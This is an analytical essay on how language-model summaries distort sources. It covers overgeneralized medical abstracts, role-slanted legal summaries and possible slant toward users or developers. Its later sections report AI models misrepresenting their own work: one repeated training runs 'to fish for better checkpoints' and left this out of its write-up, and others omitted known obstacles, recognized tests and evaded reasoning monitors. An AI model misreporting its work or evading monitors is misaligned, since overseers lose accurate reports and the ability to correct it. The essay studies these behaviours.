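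Labels showing who wrote a text affect what people say about it. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people with machine-learning expertise to judge research abstracts. Each paper had three versions: the authors' own abstract, the same abstract edited by a small Llama model, and one the model wrote from the full paper. Some participants were told who had written each abstract, while others had to guess.

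Participants were confident in their guesses about who wrote each abstract, but the guesses were unreliable. Their beliefs about who wrote an abstract affected how clear, complete and credible they found it, and they tended to prefer abstracts they thought a person had written. However, they rated the edited abstracts highest for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, and those written entirely by the model lowest.

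Survey respondents rated whether an abstract seemed logical, unbiased and trustworthy, not whether it matched the paper, so their high ratings for edited abstracts don't show that the edits were accurate. Removing a hedge could make an abstract clearer and more convincing but less accurate. Readers may not notice such a change, since even experts rating abstracts in their own field were mostly judging how well the text read.

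Akpinar and colleagues also review research on disclosure, including 13 experiments in which people trusted individuals and organizations less after learning that they had used AI. A label might therefore make readers think worse of whoever published a summary without stopping them from remembering its errors. However, the experiments used different texts and measures, and a specific warning, such as "this summary omits who took part in the study", might work better than a label that only discloses the use of AI.

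### A trial of the whole chain

Medical summaries would suit a full trial because distorting them can lead to a choice the evidence doesn't support. Researchers could take 60 recent clinical articles and use a plain prompt to have several current models summarize them. They should keep every summary, not just the distorted ones, so that the result reflects what users receive.

Readers would then see one of four texts for each article:

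- the original abstract
- the model's summary
- the same summary after specialists had restored any missing limits and hedges, changing as little else as possible
- a specialist's own summary of similar length

Comparing the model's summary with its corrected version would isolate the effect of the distortion, because the two would have nearly the same length and style. The purchase experiment lacked this comparison. Comparing the model's summary with the specialist's would show whether ordinary human summaries mislead readers as much as a model's do, which is the main point on which Grawitch disagrees with Peters and Chin-Yee.

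After reading, participants would answer questions about the finding's scope, such as which patients it covers and how long the researchers followed them. The answer options should include "the text doesn't say", to distinguish readers who notice the gap from those who have been misled into confidently answering "all patients". Participants would then decide whether to recommend the treatment to two described patients, one like those in the study and one outside its limits. A distorted summary should raise recommendations more for the patient outside the study's limits. If it raised both equally, it would only have made the treatment sound better in general.

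A trial of ordinary summaries would have to be large. Suppose 40% of the models' summaries broaden a conclusion, and reading a broadened one raises the rate of unsupported recommendations from 30% to 45%. The average increase across all summaries would then be only 6 percentage points (0.4 × 15). With one decision per reader, a trial would need about 960 readers per group for an 80% chance of detecting that increase. A trial of only broadened summaries would need about 160 per group to detect the 15-point effect. This helps explain why researchers pick extreme examples, but users can't estimate from those results how much harm to expect from ordinary summaries.

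Each participant could make several decisions, as long as the analysis accounted for one person's answers tending to be alike. The researchers should recruit both doctors and laypeople, because the two groups may read the same wording differently. They should also offer some readers a link to the full article and record who opens it, because the experiment with product reviews suggests that reading the source can correct the impression a summary gives, but doesn't show how many people would read it.

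A similar trial could test how summaries convey the balance of viewpoints. Readers would see either a set of comments with a known split, such as 70% to 30%, or a summary of them, then estimate how many commenters took each side and give their own opinion. Comparing the two groups' answers would show whether the summary had misled readers about the split and whether it had changed their opinions on the issue.

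## Which distortions are accidental and which are systematic

Whether readers can guard against a distortion depends partly on whether it consistently runs in one direction. If a model exaggerates some findings and understates others about equally, it will mislead a doctor about particular papers, but after a hundred summaries the doctor should still have a roughly correct idea of how strong such findings usually are. If the model mostly exaggerates, reading more summaries won't help, but a doctor who knows this can allow for it. A distortion that changes with whoever stands to gain is harder to allow for, because the doctor would need to know who that is each time.

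### Error, lean and slant

A random error has no consistent direction. A lean consistently goes in one direction but serves no purpose, such as the extra weight Gemini 2.5 Flash gave to whichever article on abortion came first. A slant serves someone's interest, which might be that of the user, the company that built the model, or the model itself if training rewards it for reporting success.

| Test | Random error | Lean | Slant |
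|---|---|---|---|
| Count the changes each way | About equal, given equal chances | Mostly one way | Mostly in one party's favor |
| Repeat with new sources | No pattern | Same direction | Same direction while the interest stays the same |
| Change the order or instructions | No consistent effect | May grow, shrink or reverse | May grow or shrink, but favors the same party |
| Change who benefits | No effect | No effect | Direction follows the interest |

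Rerunning the same prompt is a weak test of whether a distortion is systematic, because at temperature 0 an accidental distortion would also reappear in every run. To count as systematic, a distortion has to recur in the same direction across sources the model hasn't summarized before.

A distortion can also benefit someone without being slanted toward them. LLaMA 3.3's description of dulaglutide as "effective and safe" would please the drug's manufacturer, but the model might have described a competitor's drug just as favorably. Only a comparison of the two descriptions would show whether the wording was slanted toward the manufacturer.

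A slant can also arise without any intent to mislead. If raters prefer reports of success, training can produce a model that reports success too often.

### A sign test on the 2025 counts

The counts that Peters and Chin-Yee published can be used to test whether the distortions favor one direction. With the plain prompt, ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 medical abstracts and narrowed those of 3. Claude 2 broadened the conclusions of 10 abstracts and narrowed those of 13, out of 200 from medicine and other fields.

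A sign test leaves out the abstracts that didn't change and treats each change as a coin toss. ChatGPT-4o made 51 changes, of which only three were narrowings. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 48 to 3, in either direction, is about 1 in 50 billion. For Claude 2's 23 changes, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 13 would happen 68% of the time.

However, the medical abstracts gave models more chances to broaden conclusions than to narrow them. A model can broaden only restricted conclusions and narrow only general ones, and 80 of the 100 medical abstracts had restricted conclusions. Even a model that reworded conclusions at random would have broadened about four times as many as it narrowed. In the full set of 200, 92 conclusions were restricted and 108 were general, so the chances of broadening and narrowing were closer to equal.

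The table therefore divides each count by the number of abstracts in which that change was possible. All figures are for the plain prompt.

| Model | Restricted conclusions broadened | General conclusions narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 of 92 (25%) | 9 of 108 (8%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 41 of 92 (45%) | 8 of 108 (7%) |
| LLaMA 2 | 43 of 92 (47%) | 17 of 108 (16%) |
| Claude 2 | 10 of 92 (11%) | 13 of 108 (12%) |
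| ChatGPT-4o | 48 of 80 (60%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 of 80 (33%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 71 of 80 (89%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 of 80 (18%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 of 80 (28%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| DeepSeek | 29 of 80 (36%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |

ChatGPT-4o still clearly leans toward broader conclusions. If its 51 changes had fallen at random among the 100 abstracts, three or fewer would have landed on the 20 general ones about 3 times in 10,000. That probability is much higher than 1 in 50 billion, but still too low for chance to be a good explanation. The three GPT and LLaMA 2 models at the top of the table and LLaMA 3.3 also clearly lean that way. Claude 2 broadened and narrowed conclusions at almost the same rate.

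The uncorrected test would have given the wrong answer for two models. ChatGPT-4.5 broadened 26 abstracts and narrowed 5, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 14 and narrowed 3. If both directions were equally likely, splits this uneven would have chances of about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 80. But more abstracts could be broadened than narrowed, and after correcting for this, neither model shows a clear direction. The gaps for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek are wider but could still be due to chance, because only 20 abstracts could be narrowed.

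A model that broadens specific conclusions and narrows general ones at the same rate can still leave readers with too many broad claims. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed about one in six conclusions of each kind, but the number of general conclusions was higher by 11 in its summaries of medical abstracts than in the abstracts themselves. This happened because the abstracts contained more specific conclusions than general ones.

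Peters and Chin-Yee also retested several models with the same texts and found no significant difference between rounds (p = 0.57). This shows that the overall rate of distortion was stable, but not that the same abstracts were distorted each time.

The models differed even more when the prompt forbade inaccuracies. ChatGPT-4o broadened 61 conclusions and narrowed 1. DeepSeek broadened 67 and narrowed none, so it clearly tended to broaden under that prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 8 of 80 and narrowed 4 of 20, so it now narrowed at a higher rate than it broadened.

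### What might cause the lean

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models may have absorbed the habit of broadening conclusions from scientific writing, much as they absorb social and political biases from other text. In their data, most abstracts from multidisciplinary journals already had general conclusions, so a model trained on papers from every field might plausibly carry that style into medicine. But the companies presumably trained their models on much of the same published science, and the newer models still broadened between 18% and 89% of restricted medical conclusions, depending on the model. Inherited style can't explain that range unless the models also differ in some other way.

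A second proposal is "catastrophic forgetting", in which learning something new disrupts a skill the model already had. This could explain why a newer model makes more mistakes than an older one, but not why nearly all of ChatGPT-4o's mistakes broadened the source's conclusions. A model that had only become worse at tracking scope should also narrow conclusions more often.

Preference training would explain the direction of the distortion, because raters may like confident, widely applicable answers. Peters and Chin-Yee cite earlier studies in which training on human feedback made models more helpful but often also overconfident or less able to hedge. Those studies support only part of the explanation, because they concern confidence, and the tests of LLaMA 3.3 suggest that a model can broaden conclusions without generally making them more certain.

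To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers would need to compare summaries from the same model before and after that training, with the prompt, temperature and abstracts unchanged. The 2025 study compared finished products that differed in size, training data and much else, so it can't separate the effect of preference training from the effects of those other differences.

Peters and Chin-Yee try to work around this with an argument based on ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released as a "research preview". They reason that if optimizing a model for helpfulness makes it overgeneralize, a model still in development should do so less than a finished one. ChatGPT-4.5 generalized less often than ChatGPT-4o.

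This evidence is weak because it rests on one model, and a preview label describes how a company releases a model, not how it trained it. The prediction also fails for the other companies' models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were finished models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had been on the market for more than a year, yet with the plain prompt all three produced fewer general conclusions than the preview did.

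Models' high credibility ratings for generics are probably another symptom of whatever causes the lean. ChatGPT-5 rated generics as much more credible than laypeople did, and a model that rates a wording as credible may also tend to write it, so the ratings could help explain the lean. But they need an explanation too, which could be scientific prose or preference training.

Unread sources can't explain the 2025 results, because the models were given the complete abstract or article. Unread sources matter more for research agents, because search snippets tend to leave out a paper's limitations. Even for agents, full documents helped much less without detailed instructions, which suggests that access to the text is only part of the problem.

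Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the accuracy prompt may have backfired through something like "ironic rebound" in people, where trying not to think of something brings it to mind. They present this explanation as untested, and later results make it less likely as a general rule. Belem and colleagues found that an instruction not to make unsupported statements reduced changes of certainty in both directions. If mentioning a fault were enough to cause it, that instruction should have backfired too. The wording of the 2025 prompt, or the particular models, may instead explain its effect.

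### Summaries written for one side of a court case

None of the causes above involves anyone's interests. To test whether someone's interests can shape a summary, researchers have to vary those interests and keep the source the same. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) did this in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* with 200 rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half in criminal law and half in private law.

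OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarized each ruling four times, producing 1,600 summaries. One prompt asked only for a summary. The others assigned the role of judge, prosecutor or defense attorney in criminal cases, and of judge or attorney for either party in private ones. The judge prompt asked for impartiality, and the prosecutor prompt required attention to evidence on both sides. The attorney prompts asked for arguments that helped a client in a similar position, supporting facts, and rebuttals of likely objections.

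In a first test, o1 wrote three summaries for each role and case. Another model, o3-mini, compared them with summaries that legal experts had written for a Swiss law blog and scored them from 0 to 10 for biased omissions. The three versions for a given role scored about the same, so the results were repeatable. Judge summaries averaged 6.5, even though they were written under an instruction to be impartial, so the score seems to measure incompleteness as much as bias. Prosecutor summaries scored 0.15 points higher than judge summaries, and attorney summaries scored 0.48 to 0.57 points higher.

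The attorney summaries also contained fewer of the facts in the rulings, although they were longer. In criminal cases, o1's defense summaries averaged 670 words, compared with 337 for its summaries from the plain prompt. The additional words were probably the arguments and rebuttals specified in the attorney prompt.

A more direct test measured which side the omissions helped. GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model labeled each fact and piece of the court's reasoning as favorable, unfavorable or neutral toward one party, then checked whether the summary included it. The table shows the results for criminal cases, averaged over the two models' summaries. Each figure is the percentage of items favorable to the defense that the summaries included, minus the percentage of unfavorable items they included.

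| Summary | Facts (GPT-4o) | Facts (DeepSeek) | Reasoning (GPT-4o) | Reasoning (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | +4.7 | +4.8 | −4.4 | −6.1 |
| Judge | +2.6 | +3.0 | −7.1 | −9.7 |
| Prosecutor | +0.1 | +1.9 | −9.3 | −10.5 |
| Defense attorney | +1.2 | +4.1 | −2.5 | −3.6 |
| Experts' law blog | +1.2 | +4.1 | −3.7 | −6.2 |

The evidence is weak for Cho and colleagues' conclusion that models favor facts helpful to the assigned side. The defense summaries favored the defendant in their choice of facts no more than the experts' summaries did, and less than the summaries from the plain prompt. The differences between roles were also small compared with the variation between ways of running the analysis.

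The pattern is clearer for the court's reasoning, where defense summaries were about 7 points more favorable to the defendant than prosecutor summaries. Both evaluators agreed on the size of this gap. But the defense and prosecutor prompts asked for different kinds of document, so the gap reflects that difference as well as each side's interest.

The private-law cases avoid that problem and provide the cleanest comparison in the study, because the attorneys for the two parties received the same instructions and only the client changed. They also showed the weakest effect. Summaries for the plaintiff favored the plaintiff's facts more than summaries for the other party did, by 1.6 points when GPT-4o scored them and 2.5 points when DeepSeek did. On reasoning, the two models' scores differed on which role favored the plaintiff more.

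Three annotators with Swiss legal training, who rated the summaries of ten cases, saw a much larger difference. They judged all of o1's defense summaries favorable to the defense, compared with fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries. Only five of the cases were criminal, so each percentage is based on at most 15 judgments. The defense summaries also openly argued for the client, as instructed, so a lawyer was unlikely to call them neutral.

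The annotators' verdicts contrast with the small differences in content, which suggests that much of the slant came from how the summaries used the material. Two summaries can include the same facts while one presents them as grounds for acquittal and the other as grounds for conviction. Checking only whether each fact appears will not detect this difference in framing.

The experiment shows that models can slant a summary on request. This isn't a problem for an attorney who asks for arguments in a client's favor. Cho and colleagues are more concerned that a model might infer someone's profession from earlier conversations and tailor its summaries without being asked. They call this "stakeholder drift bias", but they didn't test it. All the slanted summaries in their study came from prompts that named a role.

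### Reports on the model's own work

A model's final report on a long task is also a summary, and its source is the record of what the model did. If users or training reward apparent success, the model has an incentive to report the work as successful.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which models did machine-learning research and wrote up the results. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way of training a language model. The researchers compared the models' results with those of a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, while Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

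Both write-ups made the work look more successful than it was. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a good score. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some measures, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them. Both described their methods at length, although the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work they drew on.

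The distortion came from what the models left out and how much space they gave to the rest. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue, so both could have passed a sentence-by-sentence check.

Two newer models, whose training data probably included the human paper, did something similar. GPT-6 Astra based its method on a partial reconstruction of the paper's technique but did not mention the technique or credit earlier work. Fable 5.1 presented one change as its main innovation, though it contributed little to the score.

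OpenAI found a related problem in its own models. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) gives a missing file as an example and says that extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

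All of these omissions favor the model, which is consistent with a self-serving slant. They could also come from a general habit of keeping headline results and dropping complications, which would carry over to the model's descriptions of its own work. Lee and colleagues found that models' summaries of company filings also dropped caveats disproportionately, even though the models had no stake in those companies.

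If a model omits steps by accident, it should leave out successful steps about as often as failed ones. If it mostly leaves out failures, researchers could give it the same record twice, presented once as its own work and once as a colleague's. A general bias toward good news would affect both reports equally. If the model disclosed the colleague's repeated runs but not its own, the omissions would be self-serving.

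### Evidence of intention

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists a test called "Blocker Deception". Counting omissions can't establish the intention that the name implies. A model might fail to mention a missing file because it treated it as unimportant, because it lost track of it during a long task, or because mentioning it would make the work look incomplete.

The records of the Epoch AI experiment show that both models had recognized, before finishing, that repeating the runs would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model that happened to score well. Ignorance therefore can't explain the repeats. Why the models left them out of the write-up is a separate question, and Owen and Bye consider it unclear whether the behavior reflects deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence.

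This kind of evidence may become less dependable. Mowshowitz also cites OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. If a model reports obstacles more carefully when it recognizes a test, the measured rate of omission will be too low. If researchers can no longer tell from its reasoning why it left something out, they will have to rely on experiments that change the incentives.

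### Slant toward the user or the developer

Preference training could also teach a model to slant its summaries toward what the user already believes. Cho and colleagues cite earlier research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to fit their answers to a user's beliefs or preferences. Researchers often attribute sycophancy to raters rewarding agreement. Models have more room for it when answering a question than when summarizing a fixed text, so the effect may not be the same size in both. The legal study varied the user's assigned role, not their opinion. A closer test would have users state opposite views on a policy, then ask for a plain summary of the same article about it.

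There is some indirect evidence on whether models favor the companies that built them. When Singha Roy and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade three research agents for overstatement, it ranked Google's own agent last, as did the human annotator and the judges from OpenAI and Anthropic. That counts against strong favoritism in grading, at least in this case. But grading claims against evidence is a different task from summarizing a news story about the model's own developer, where the model could slant the summary by softening a verb or leaving out a paragraph.

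The name-swapping test for political parties could also show whether models favor their developers, if it included models from at least two companies. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both softened criticism of OpenAI more often than the same criticism of Anthropic, that would be a shared bias, perhaps from the news coverage in their training data. Bias toward the developer would require each company's model to soften criticism of its own developer more often.
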